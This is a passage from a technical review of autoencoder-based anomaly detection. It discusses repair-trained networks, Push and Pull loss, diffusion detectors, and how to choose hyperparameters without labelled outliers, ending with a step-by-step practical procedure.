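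Other groups have had trouble getting good results from it. When Yoon and colleagues retrained it on held-out digits in 2021, its mean AUROC was 0.423, below chance. On CIFAR-10 they could not get it to detect random noise reliably and left it out of the comparison. Yamaç and colleagues list an F1-score of 0.498 for it on Arrhythmia, a dataset of heart recordings, where an isolation forest scored 0.530. Even a well-fitted density over codes can miss an outlier, because the encoder may give the outlier an ordinary code, and detection then depends on the reconstruction error.

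*MSS-PAE* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) instead changes the score in the input space. It shifts the input towards its neighbours in the dataset, then measures the distance between the shifted point and the autoencoder's copy of the original input. An inlier hardly moves, so its score stays low. If every inlier lies within 2 units of the origin and the input is (100, 100), the shifted point lands among the inliers, so even a perfect copy at (100, 100) produces a large score.

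In a 2023 test on 32 real datasets, this method raised the performance of several autoencoder detectors by an average of 20%. But it requires a search for neighbours, which an autoencoder otherwise avoids, and it depends on those neighbours being inliers. In contaminated data, outliers in a tight cluster would shift towards each other and keep their low scores.

### Training to repair corrupted images

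In *Self-supervised Autoencoders for Visual Anomaly Detection* (2024), Bauer, Nakajima and Müller introduced a way to corrupt normal images and a loss that trains the network to repair them. Bauer (2026), in *Rethinking Structural Anomaly Detection*, explains why this should work on real defects too. An ideal detector, on this account, satisfies

f(x) = x if and only if x is normal,

where f is the whole network. An ordinary autoencoder trains for only one direction of that condition, the copying of normal inputs. Training on corrupted images supplies examples for the other.

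The corruption blends an unrelated texture y into a normal image x through a smooth mask m, whose values lie between 0 and 1:

x̂ = m·y + (1 − m)·x.

The network receives x̂ and learns to return x. The loss weights the damaged and undamaged areas separately. The network does not need a bottleneck, because copying the whole input would leave the texture in place and give a high loss.

Bauer wants f to approximate a conservative projection, which changes as few pixels as possible, instead of the usual projection onto the nearest point. Suppose normal images have three equal pixels, and a defect turns (2, 2, 2) into (2, 2, 5). The usual projection returns (3, 3, 3), which changes all three pixels and has a squared error of 6. The conservative projection returns (2, 2, 2), which has a squared error of 9. The larger error makes the defect easier to detect, and because it all comes from the defective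 pixel, it also shows where the defect is.

Bauer proves that when several repairs are possible, the best output under squared error is their average, so a damaged button that could have been black or white comes out grey. This flaw matters little for detection, as long as the grey differs from the damage.

The argument for generalisation is that the network learns to move inputs towards the normal images by some factor ρ below 1:

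dist(f(x̂), M) ≤ ρ · dist(x̂, M),

where M is the set of normal images. Masks of varying opacity encourage this, since the network sees both faint and severe versions of the same damage and must return the same image. The inequality cannot hold for every possible input if M consists of separate clusters. Repeated passes would then have to pull the connected space of all images apart into disconnected pieces, which a continuous network cannot do. So a blind spot in the gap can survive even this kind of training.

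On two sets of industrial photographs, MVTec-AD and VisA, the network's image-level AUROC was 0.999 and 0.985, level with the best methods in the comparison. An ordinary autoencoder scored 0.630 and 0.549, but the two networks differed in more than their training data, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of corruption. Bauer also removed cluttered backgrounds from some VisA images and took the competitors' scores from earlier publications. On one measure of how fully each defect is marked, the network scored 0.822 on VisA, well below the best method's 0.971. Bauer considers that measure less trustworthy because marking too much can raise the score.

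The method also requires choosing the corruptions, which introduces assumptions about what outliers look like. Bauer argues that the network learns in general to replace whatever does not fit its surroundings, rather than to respond to particular textures. But this does not cover logical anomalies, in which every part looks normal and only the combination is wrong. If a box contains two identical cables instead of two different ones, for example, the network has nothing to repair locally. Bauer accepts that the method cannot fully handle these anomalies.

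### Push and Pull, and Nested Manifold Carving

Yamaç and colleagues proposed a more explicit penalty for copying in September 2026. Take a normal input s, a corrupted version s̃, and the network's output ŝ for s̃. If δ is the distance from s to s̃, the Push and Pull loss is

‖ŝ − s‖ + max(0, αδ − ‖ŝ − s̃‖).

The first term pulls the output towards the clean input, and the second pushes it away from the corrupted input until the distance between them is at least αδ. Training also includes the ordinary reconstruction loss on clean inputs. When α = 0, the push disappears and the method becomes a denoising autoencoder.

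Suppose s is at 0, s̃ is at 2 and α = 1. If the output copies the corruption, the pull and push terms are both 2. They are both 1 if the output is 1, and both 0 if it is 0. Between 0 and 2, the push therefore doubles the loss, which strengthens denoising without changing the best output. With α = 2, the loss is 2 at 0 but also at −1 and −2, so a larger margin can make overshooting no worse than a perfect repair. Yamaç and colleagues argue that such margins make sense when real inliers lie near the ideal surface but not exactly on it. In their tests, performance levelled off at α of 2 or 3.

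Nested Manifold Carving applies the same loss a second time. After training the first autoencoder, they freeze it and train another one on its codes, again with corrupted versions to push away from. The first decoder then turns the repaired code back into an image. This is meant to remove outliers that the first stage copied because they combine parts of several kinds of inlier. The table shows the AUROC with the digits 4, 5 and 7 as inliers:

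| Training | One stage | Two stages |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.893 | 0.893 |
| Denoising | 0.895 | 0.895 |
| Push and Pull | 0.897 | 0.909 |
| Push and Pull with a sparsity penalty | 0.903 | 0.928 |

With one stage, the first three rows differ by no more than the variation between random seeds. The second stage helps only with the push, since a plain autoencoder trained on codes can copy them unchanged. How much it helps depends on what the first stage missed. It raised the AUROC from 0.722 to 0.816 with seven digits as inliers and 1, 3 and 7 as outliers, but only from 0.921 to 0.922 with 1, 2, 5, 7 and 8 as inliers. Adding sparsity does not reliably help either, and on the seven-digit set it lowered the two-stage AUROC to 0.782.

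The largest gains came when the outliers were photographs with blur, noise, rain or underwater distortion. Over 16 tests, the mean AUROC was 0.504 for a plain autoencoder, 0.929 with Push and Pull and 0.941 with the second stage. Training used artificial blur, noise, resampling and compression, but no rain or underwater images, so some of the ability to detect damaged photographs carried over to new kinds of damage.

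The squared error on clean photographs was about 90 times as large with Push and Pull as with the plain autoencoder. But Push and Pull was better at detecting strongly blurred photographs. Its error on them was about 20 times its error on clean ones, while the plain autoencoder copied them almost as well as clean ones. Comparing the two methods by validation loss on clean images would therefore have made the better detector look much worse.

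On standard benchmarks the second stage added little. The mean AUROC on CIFAR-10, with one class at a time as the inliers, was 0.713 after one stage and 0.717 after two, compared with 0.696 for the best earlier method listed. Yamaç and colleagues used validation data that included outliers to decide when to stop training, so these scores are probably somewhat too high. Their guarantee covers only the neighbourhoods that the corruptions reach, so the autoencoder may still reconstruct an outlier well if it is unlike any of the corruptions. The user also has to choose the number of stages by hand.

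### Diffusion models and an adjustable bottleneck

A denoising diffusion model learns to remove noise of every strength. A detector based on one adds noise to an input up to a chosen level, uses the network to remove it step by step, and compares the result with the original. The noise acts as a bottleneck because adding more of it leaves less information about the input. The model returns almost any input unchanged when there is very little noise, but too much noise makes it produce a normal image unrelated to the input, so inliers get large errors too.

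Underfitting and overfitting therefore still have to be balanced, but with a setting that can be changed after training. Graham and colleagues make this the main argument for the approach in *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection* (2022). They write that earlier methods needed a bottleneck tuned to each pairing of inliers and outliers, and that an earlier diffusion detector needed a noise level tuned to each dataset. They instead reconstruct each input from a range of noise levels, so they don't have to find a single correct one.

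*Diffusion Denoising Process for Perceptron Bias in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) also sees control over the noise as an advantage, but reaches the opposite conclusion about mixing noise levels, saying that mixing them makes a good outlier score harder to design. Using many levels avoids having to choose one, but still requires choosing the range and deciding how to combine the errors.

Step-by-step denoising can also expose an outlier midway between two clusters, which had zero error at every noise level with a single pass. An ideal single-pass denoiser returns an average of the possible clean inputs, which for the midpoint is the midpoint itself. An ideal diffusion model returns one of the possible clean inputs, so the output usually falls on one side or the other. For the two Gaussian clusters at −3 and 3, with noise of unit variance, the average squared error at the midpoint is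 about 4, compared with less than 1 for an inlier at 3. The outlier is therefore easy to detect on average, though a single noisy copy can still be misleading.

*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that an image's complexity strongly affects the likelihood a diffusion model gives it, as with other likelihood-based models. The paper proposes a score that corrects the likelihood for complexity instead of using reconstruction error. This score performed about as well as the leading detectors based on generative models.

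The main practical objection to diffusion-based detectors is that they are slow. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *RcAE* that a diffusion model often needs dozens or hundreds of denoising steps per image, and a detector that uses several noise levels has to repeat much of that work. They built a smaller alternative that applies one shared encoder several times and then one shared decoder the same number of times. Defects should fade with each round, while a second network restores fine detail in the normal areas.

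Wu and colleagues report that their detector is about as accurate as recent diffusion models, with about a tenth of the parameters and much faster scoring. Besides reconstruction error, the detector relies on a third network, trained on artificial defects, that compares the successive copies and marks the defects. Some of the accuracy must come from that training, so the result does not prove that repeated compression can replace diffusion.

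## Choosing the settings without labelled outliers

Every method of improving reconstruction error requires choosing a setting, such as the latent dimension, the noise level, the set of corruptions or when to stop training. With labelled outliers, the choice is easy because one can train several autoencoders and keep the one with the highest AUROC. Without labels, the loss is an unreliable guide because it can keep falling while detection gets worse. The best setting also depends on the dataset. In the medical experiments on latent dimension, a code of four values was best for chest X-rays but poor for the Brain Tumor scans.

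### How much the settings matter

Ding, Zhao and Akoglu (2022), in *Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Deep Outlier Detection*, trained more than 35,000 models to measure how much detection depends on the settings. They tested a plain autoencoder, the robust deep autoencoder, RandNet, DeepSVDD (which trains a network to map inliers close to a single point) and GANomaly (which uses adversarial training).

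The plain autoencoder had 81 settings, combining three values each for the number of encoder layers, the factor by which each layer narrows, the learning rate and the number of training iterations. In the main experiment, handwritten fours were the inliers and the other nine digits, subsampled to 10%, were the outliers. In clean training, the networks learned from fours alone and scored new images, while in contaminated training they learned from the mixture and scored the same images. The table gives the AUROC of the four detectors in this experiment.

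| Detector | Training | Worst setting | Mean over settings | Best setting | Scores averaged over all settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | Clean | 0.874 | 0.931 | 0.982 | 0.953 |
| Plain autoencoder | Contaminated | 0.763 | 0.857 | 0.912 | 0.905 |
| Robust autoencoder | Clean | 0.818 | 0.889 | 0.960 | 0.894 |
| Robust autoencoder | Contaminated | 0.623 | 0.863 | 0.934 | 0.868 |
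| DeepSVDD | Clean | 0.758 | 0.924 | 0.966 | 0.959 |
| DeepSVDD | Contaminated | 0.675 | 0.817 | 0.917 | 0.931 |
| GANomaly | Clean | 0.175 | 0.789 | 0.957 | 0.869 |
| GANomaly | Contaminated | 0.291 | 0.672 | 0.866 | 0.739 |

The mean is what someone can expect from a combination of settings picked at random. For the plain autoencoder, it was about 0.05 below the best combination, whether the training data was clean or contaminated. The robust autoencoder is meant for contaminated data, and its mean on that data was slightly higher than the plain one's. But it has six settings to choose instead of four, and its worst combination was far worse.

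Ding and colleagues also tried picking the model with the lowest training loss, as someone without labels might. That model was often much worse than one picked at random, even though finding it requires training every model. *Hyperparameter Optimization for Unsupervised Outlier Detection* (2022) reports the same problem for the robust autoencoder. Picking the lowest loss did worst of all the selection strategies it compared on 39 datasets.

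The problem also affects other detectors. *How to pick the best anomaly detector?* (2025) tuned classifiers that search for unusual events in particle physics. Choosing their settings by cross-entropy loss gave worse detection than choosing them by a purpose-built metric, which also needs no labels.

Such large differences between settings make published comparisons hard to trust. In 2022, Ding and colleagues surveyed papers on deep outlier detection and found that most use one "recommended" configuration without explaining where it came from. Some tune a few settings on labelled validation data, and several choose important settings by their results on the test data. Zhou and Paffenroth's choice of λ for the robust autoencoder is one example.

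The published results also tended to be better than the average across settings. GANomaly's published AUROC for detecting fours among the other digits was 0.795, but its mean over 162 settings was 0.668. For RandNet on Thyroid, a medical dataset, the figures were 0.904 and 0.822. This doesn't prove that anyone tuned on test data, since a sensible default should beat a randomly chosen setting. But someone who applies a recommended setting to new data can't count on getting the published AUROC.

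### Averaging over settings

Averaging avoids having to pick one setting. If e₁(x), …, eₘ(x) are the reconstruction errors of an input x under m autoencoders with different settings, its score is

s(x) = (1/m) Σ eⱼ(x).

For the plain autoencoder, averaging the scores gave an AUROC of 0.953 with clean training and 0.905 with contaminated training. Both are well above the mean for single models, and the second is close to the result of the best single setting. With contaminated training, the averaged DeepSVDD scores beat the best single setting.

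Ding and colleagues suggest that averaging helps because different settings produce diverse models. If only some of the networks reconstruct an outlier well, the others keep its average score high. Averaging cannot help with an outlier that every network reconstructs well, such as a plain grey image among photographs.

Their formula averages the raw errors across networks, so networks with larger errors count for more. Suppose a well-fitted network gives an inlier an error of 0.1 and an outlier 0.3, while an underfitted one gives them 10 and 9. The averages are 5.05 and 4.65, so the inlier wrongly ranks above the outlier. Dividing each network's errors by their mean before averaging gives 0.78 and 1.22, which puts the outlier first.

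Training dozens of networks separately is slow. ROBOD, the ensemble that Ding and colleagues built, trains many of them at once:

1. To vary the depth, skip connections give the input several routes through one large autoencoder. The shortest uses only the outermost encoder and decoder layers, the next uses the two outermost pairs, and so on. Each route is an autoencoder of a different depth, and training minimises the sum of their errors.
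2. To vary the width, several networks share one weight matrix W in each layer. Network i uses W multiplied, entry by entry, by the matrix sᵢrᵢᵀ, where sᵢ and rᵢ are vectors of its own. Fixing some entries of rᵢ at zero switches off the corresponding units, which makes that network narrower.
3. As an option, each network trains on a random 10% or 50% of the data and scores only the rest. As in POTATOES, some of the networks that score an outlier may then have trained on nothing like it.

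With six depths and eight widths, one training run produces 48 autoencoders. Changing other settings, such as the learning rate, still requires separate runs. On the fours, training the whole ensemble separately took 24,192 seconds, ROBOD took 4,521 seconds, and the version that trains on 10% of the data took 2,241 seconds. Across eight datasets, that version took 2% to 10% as long as separate training.

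In Ding and colleagues' 2022 tests, ROBOD's shortcuts raised AUROC on four of the eight datasets and lowered it on the other four, compared with training the ensemble's networks separately. They attribute the gains to shared weights limiting overfitting. The drop was clearest on Thyroid, where ROBOD scored 0.861 and the separate networks 0.930. In Huang and colleagues' 2024 comparison, ROBOD beat a single autoencoder on average precision but not on AUROC.

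Using an ensemble still requires choosing a range of settings. On the fours, an ensemble of separately trained networks had an AUROC of 0.861 with two to four encoder layers, but 0.774 with six to nine. Even so, choosing a range is safer than choosing a single configuration. When Ding and colleagues varied the ranges, the ensemble's AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.028, compared with 0.098 for single networks. About 20 networks were enough for stable results, and adding more improved them little.

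### Judging a model by its outputs

Another option is to train many models and estimate their quality from their outlier scores. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *The Need for Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection*, tested seven families of measures for doing this on 39 datasets. The 297 candidate models came from eight detectors, none of them autoencoders, with various settings.

Some measures look at one model at a time. The Xie–Beni index, for example, divides a model's scores into a top group, with as many inputs as there are outliers, and the rest. If the groups have mean scores c₁ and c₂, the index is

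[Σ(top) (s − c₁)² + Σ(rest) (s − c₂)²] / [n(c₁ − c₂)²],

where n is the number of inputs. A low value means two tight groups that lie far apart. But suppose two models each give one input an error of 10 and nine inputs an error of 1. Both get a perfect index of zero, even if one has picked out the outlier and the other an unusual inlier. The index also requires the number of outliers, which is rarely known. EntropyStop's loss entropy does not need that number, but it also cannot tell which inputs have the large errors.

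Other measures of this type are based on how tightly most of the scores cluster, or on how easily a separate classifier can isolate the high-scoring inputs. In the 2023 review, none of the measures computed from one model at a time did significantly better than random selection.

Consensus measures compare models with each other. *A Large-scale Study on Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection* (2021), an earlier version of the review, gives the formula for one of them, model centrality:

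Cᵢ = (1/(N − 1)) Σ Bᵢⱼ, over all j ≠ i,

where N is the number of models and Bᵢⱼ measures how similarly models i and j rank the inputs. The model with the highest value wins. This assumes that good models agree with each other while bad ones go wrong in different ways. Ma and colleagues found consensus measures better than random selection, but no better than a single isolation forest with default settings, which needs no pool of models.

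Consensus is a doubtful guide for choosing among autoencoders because they often make the same mistakes. On the Camelyon16 tissue images, the ranking was reversed at every latent dimension, so the model that agreed most with the others would probably have reversed it too. Still, *A Domain Knowledge Informed Approach for Anomaly Detection* (2025) lists model centrality and validation reconstruction error among the main options when the only available data comes from healthy machines.

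### Learning from earlier datasets

Some methods use labels from other datasets, assuming that settings which worked there will also work on the new one. *Automatic Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection* (Zhao et al., 2021) proposed MetaOD, which describes each dataset by summary features and recommends a model based on results from similar labelled datasets. After training, it chooses from more than 300 models in under a second.

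HPOD, proposed in *Hyperparameter Optimization for Unsupervised Outlier Detection*, also uses the new model's outputs. It trains a regression on past datasets to predict average precision from the settings, the features of the dataset and several consensus measures. These measures are weak evidence by themselves, but the regression can learn how much weight to give them. On a new dataset, HPOD trains a model with promising settings, predicts its performance, and uses the prediction to decide which settings to try next.

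In the 2022 experiments with the robust autoencoder, HPOD did significantly better than random choice, and slightly better than averaging and MetaOD (p-values of 0.038 and 0.040). These results may overstate HPOD's performance, because the collection contains some datasets twice, from two different libraries. For example, both versions of Pima, a medical dataset, have 768 inputs, 8 features and 34.9% outliers. HPOD was tested on one dataset at a time and trained on the other 38, so when it was tested on one version of Pima, its training data included the other.

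Ding, Zhao and Akoglu (2024) proposed a faster method, HYPER, in *Fast Unsupervised Deep Outlier Model Selection with Hypernetworks*. A hypernetwork takes settings as input and outputs the weights of an autoencoder with those settings, which avoids training each candidate from scratch. A second model, trained on past labelled datasets, predicts each candidate's AUROC. HYPER alternates between training the hypernetwork around the current settings and moving to the settings with the highest predicted AUROC.

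The 2024 experiments compared strategies for tuning a plain autoencoder on 35 tabular datasets. For each dataset, the best setting has rank 0 and the worst has rank 1.

| Strategy | Uses labelled past datasets | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings of the PyOD library | No | 0.595 |
| Random choice | No | 0.560 |
| Model centrality | No | 0.564 |
| The setting with the best past average | Yes | 0.467 |
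| MetaOD | Yes | 0.392 |
| ELECT, which trains candidate models on the new data | Yes | 0.362 |
| HYPER | Yes | 0.295 |

Neither the library's defaults nor model centrality did better than random choice. Reusing the setting with the best average performance on past datasets helped noticeably, and it takes no computation on the new dataset. HYPER took 14 minutes per dataset on average, compared with 59 for ELECT.

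HYPER's gains depend on how similar the past datasets are to the new one. When it learned from tasks with the digits 0 to 5 and then tuned autoencoders for eight tasks with the digits 6 to 9, the mean AUROC was 0.823, compared with 0.724 for random choice. When it learned from digits and tuned for clothing, its mean was 0.845, compared with 0.842 for random choice, and it did worse than random choice on three of the five tasks. Ding and colleagues suggest that digits and clothing have too little in common.

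*We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (2025) argues that existing selection methods bring limited benefit because outlier detection covers such varied problems. It proposes reusing settings only between datasets that share a type of outlier, a kind of data and similar processing constraints, though it acknowledges that even this does not guarantee similar performance. The results on clothing support this advice, but a new application may have no labelled datasets of the right kind.

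### Stand-in outliers

People without suitable past datasets can create a validation set from stand-in outliers, such as corrupted inliers or images from another collection, and choose the setting that detects them best. This assumes that settings that detect the stand-ins well will also detect the real outliers well.

A small example shows how badly this can go wrong. Suppose the inliers have variances of 100, 4 and 0.01 in three perpendicular directions, and the choice is between linear autoencoders with one and two code values. The stand-ins are 1 unit from the inliers in the direction with variance 0.01, and the real outliers are 8 units from them in the direction with variance 4. Otherwise, both groups vary as the inliers do.

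| Code values | AUROC on stand-ins | AUROC on real outliers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.995 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

With one code value, the inliers' variation in the direction with variance 4 hides the small displacement of the stand-ins. A second code value removes that variation from the error and makes the stand-ins easy to detect, but the autoencoder then also reconstructs the displacement of the real outliers. Validation on the stand-ins therefore selects a detector that is no better than chance at detecting the real outliers.

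Something similar probably happened to the plain autoencoder in Yoon and colleagues' 2021 paper. They chose its latent dimension using grey images as stand-ins for outliers, and it then detected the digit 9 far less well than an autoencoder with a latent dimension of eight did in their separate sweep.

Stand-ins can also be too easy to detect. If those in the example were 100 units away instead of 1, both autoencoders would detect them perfectly, and the validation set could not be used to choose between the two models. *Anomaly-Free Self-Optimization via AUC Bounds* (2026), which studies unusual machine sounds, addresses this by learning how to rescale its artificial outliers. It then tunes continuous settings, such as the weights of an ensemble, by optimising a bound derived from the AUROC. Rescaling would not help in the table's example, because the stand-ins there lie in the wrong direction.

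Better ways of making stand-ins have not solved the problem of choosing a detector without labels. In July 2026, *Training-Free Model Selection and Domain-Aware Score Calibration for First-Shot Anomalous Sound Detection* still called it an open problem and pointed to an earlier experiment in which this kind of validation had failed.

### Library defaults

Many users accept their software's defaults. Zhao's *Using Auto Encoder with Outlier Detection* gives the code for the Keras version of the autoencoder in PyOD, a popular Python library for outlier detection. By default, this autoencoder has hidden layers of 64, 32, 32 and 64 units, trains for 100 epochs, randomly switches off 20% of the units during training and penalises large outputs in every layer. If the data has fewer than 32 features, the default network stops with an error.

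The default scaling doesn't match the default output layer. The code rescales each feature to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so many values are negative, but the sigmoid output layer can only produce values between 0 and 1. However well the network trains, a feature value of −2 adds at least 4 to the squared error and a value of +2 adds at least 1, so unusually low values look more suspicious than equally unusual high ones.

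The default threshold is also set on the assumption that 10% of the training data are outliers, so it flags about 100 of 1,000 training inputs whether they include 200 outliers or none.

### Whether simpler detectors do better

Tuning an autoencoder is worthwhile only if it then beats detectors that need less tuning. Bouman, Bukhsh and Heskes (2024) compared 33 detectors on 52 tabular datasets in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms on Real-world Data*. They averaged each detector's AUROC over a range of sensible settings without tuning, using nine settings for the autoencoder.

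The extended isolation forest, which separates inputs with randomly slanted cuts, was significantly better than most of the other detectors. It worked best on datasets whose outliers lie in regions that are sparse compared with the whole dataset, while the distance to the nearest neighbours worked best when those regions are sparse only compared with their surroundings. Bouman and colleagues conclude that these two detectors are enough for data of this kind. Averaging over settings is fair to a user who has to choose them without labelled outliers, but it doesn't measure how well a well-tuned autoencoder could perform.

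Autoencoders show no clear advantage on other tabular benchmarks either. According to Bouman and colleagues, Han and colleagues compared 14 unsupervised detectors with standard settings on 47 datasets in their 2022 benchmark, ADBench, and found no significant differences.

Autoencoders do better on images. The table shows AUROCs from the 2022 ROBOD experiments, all with contaminated training data. The figures for the single autoencoder and the isolation forest are means over their settings, which differ from those in the first experiment on the fours.

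| Inliers or dataset | Single autoencoder | ROBOD | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 4 | 0.814 | **0.880** | 0.842 |
| Digit 5 | 0.736 | **0.814** | 0.701 |
| Digit 8 | 0.833 | **0.878** | 0.705 |
| Photographs of aeroplanes | **0.603** | 0.594 | 0.429 |
| Photographs of cars | 0.592 | 0.592 | **0.627** |
| Cardio (tabular) | 0.871 | 0.935 | **0.941** |
| Thyroid (tabular) | 0.811 | 0.861 | **0.979** |
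| Lympho (tabular) | 0.894 | 0.987 | **0.995** |

ROBOD was clearly better than the isolation forest on digits, but the forest did better on all three tabular datasets and ran much faster. Neither worked well on photographs. Simple detectors can improve with tuning too. In 2022, HPOD chose settings for the isolation forest that worked significantly better than its defaults, so comparing a tuned autoencoder with an untuned forest favours the autoencoder.

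*OOD-RL-Bench* compared eight detectors in July 2026 on a simulated moon lander, introducing nine kinds of fault partway through its flights. The autoencoder ranked fifth, with a mean AUROC of 0.705, and was not the best detector for any fault. An ensemble that predicts the next state from the current state and action had the highest mean, 0.874. A detector based on simple statistics of recent time steps reached 0.839.

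At a threshold that catches 95% of the faulty time steps, the autoencoder would also flag 67% of normal ones, compared with 38% for the leading ensemble. But at the thresholds the benchmark used, the autoencoder triggered an alarm sooner, after 130 steps on average compared with 272 for the ensemble. The benchmark covers only one environment and one control policy, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

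### A practical procedure

No selection method is reliable enough to use alone, but the evidence supports the following procedure:

1. Run an isolation forest and a nearest-neighbour detector first. They are strong on tabular data and need little tuning. If the autoencoder later disagrees with them, the disagreements are worth inspecting.

2. Hold out some inputs that are very likely to be inliers. If the training data may contain outliers, stop each network with EntropyStop or partition the data as POTATOES does, since both methods improved detection on contaminated data.

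3. Train at least 20 autoencoders with different widths, depths, learning rates and training times. Do not select the one with the lowest loss, which often did worse than a random pick. Drop only the networks that copy held-out inliers no better than the mean of the training data would, because they have learned almost nothing about the structure of the data.

4. If labelled datasets from the same application exist, use them to narrow the range of settings. Reusing the best past setting beat the library's defaults on tabular data, but experience with digits hardly helped with clothing.

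5. Divide each network's errors by its mean error on the held-out inliers, then average them. Averaging beat the mean single model for all four detectors in the experiment on the fours, and the division stops an underfitted network from dominating.

6. Test the averaged score on several sets of stand-ins, and keep the results separate. Include blurred or plain inputs, new combinations of familiar parts and points far outside the data, because autoencoders have failed on all of these. Use the results to find weaknesses, since the setting with the highest AUROC on one set may be poor for real outliers.

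7. Search for inputs far from the data that the networks copy too well. For a code of two values, decode a grid of codes that extends beyond those of the training data, as Bouman and Heskes did in 2025. For a wider code, start from random codes and follow the gradient towards lower error. Bouman and Heskes suggested this without testing it, but Yoon and colleagues used a similar search during training in 2021, and detection was much worse without it. Keep the results whose averaged error is below the detection threshold and whose distance to the nearest training input is larger than for almost any held-out inlier.

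8. Look at what the search found. Some results will be harmless, like the steeply slanted 1 that one network copied well. If others are real outliers, add the distance to the nearest training inputs, or the Mahalanobis distance of the code, to the score. Repeat the search after any retraining, because regions of low error can appear or disappear within an epoch. Finding nothing does not prove that there are no such regions.

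9. Set the threshold from the held-out inliers, then have an expert label some of the inputs with the highest scores. Soenen and colleagues proposed tuning on a small labelled validation set in 2021, and these labels can start one. But the highest scores reveal only outliers that the autoencoders already detect, so the expert should also label inputs that the isolation forest or the nearest-neighbour detector ranks high and the autoencoders rank low.
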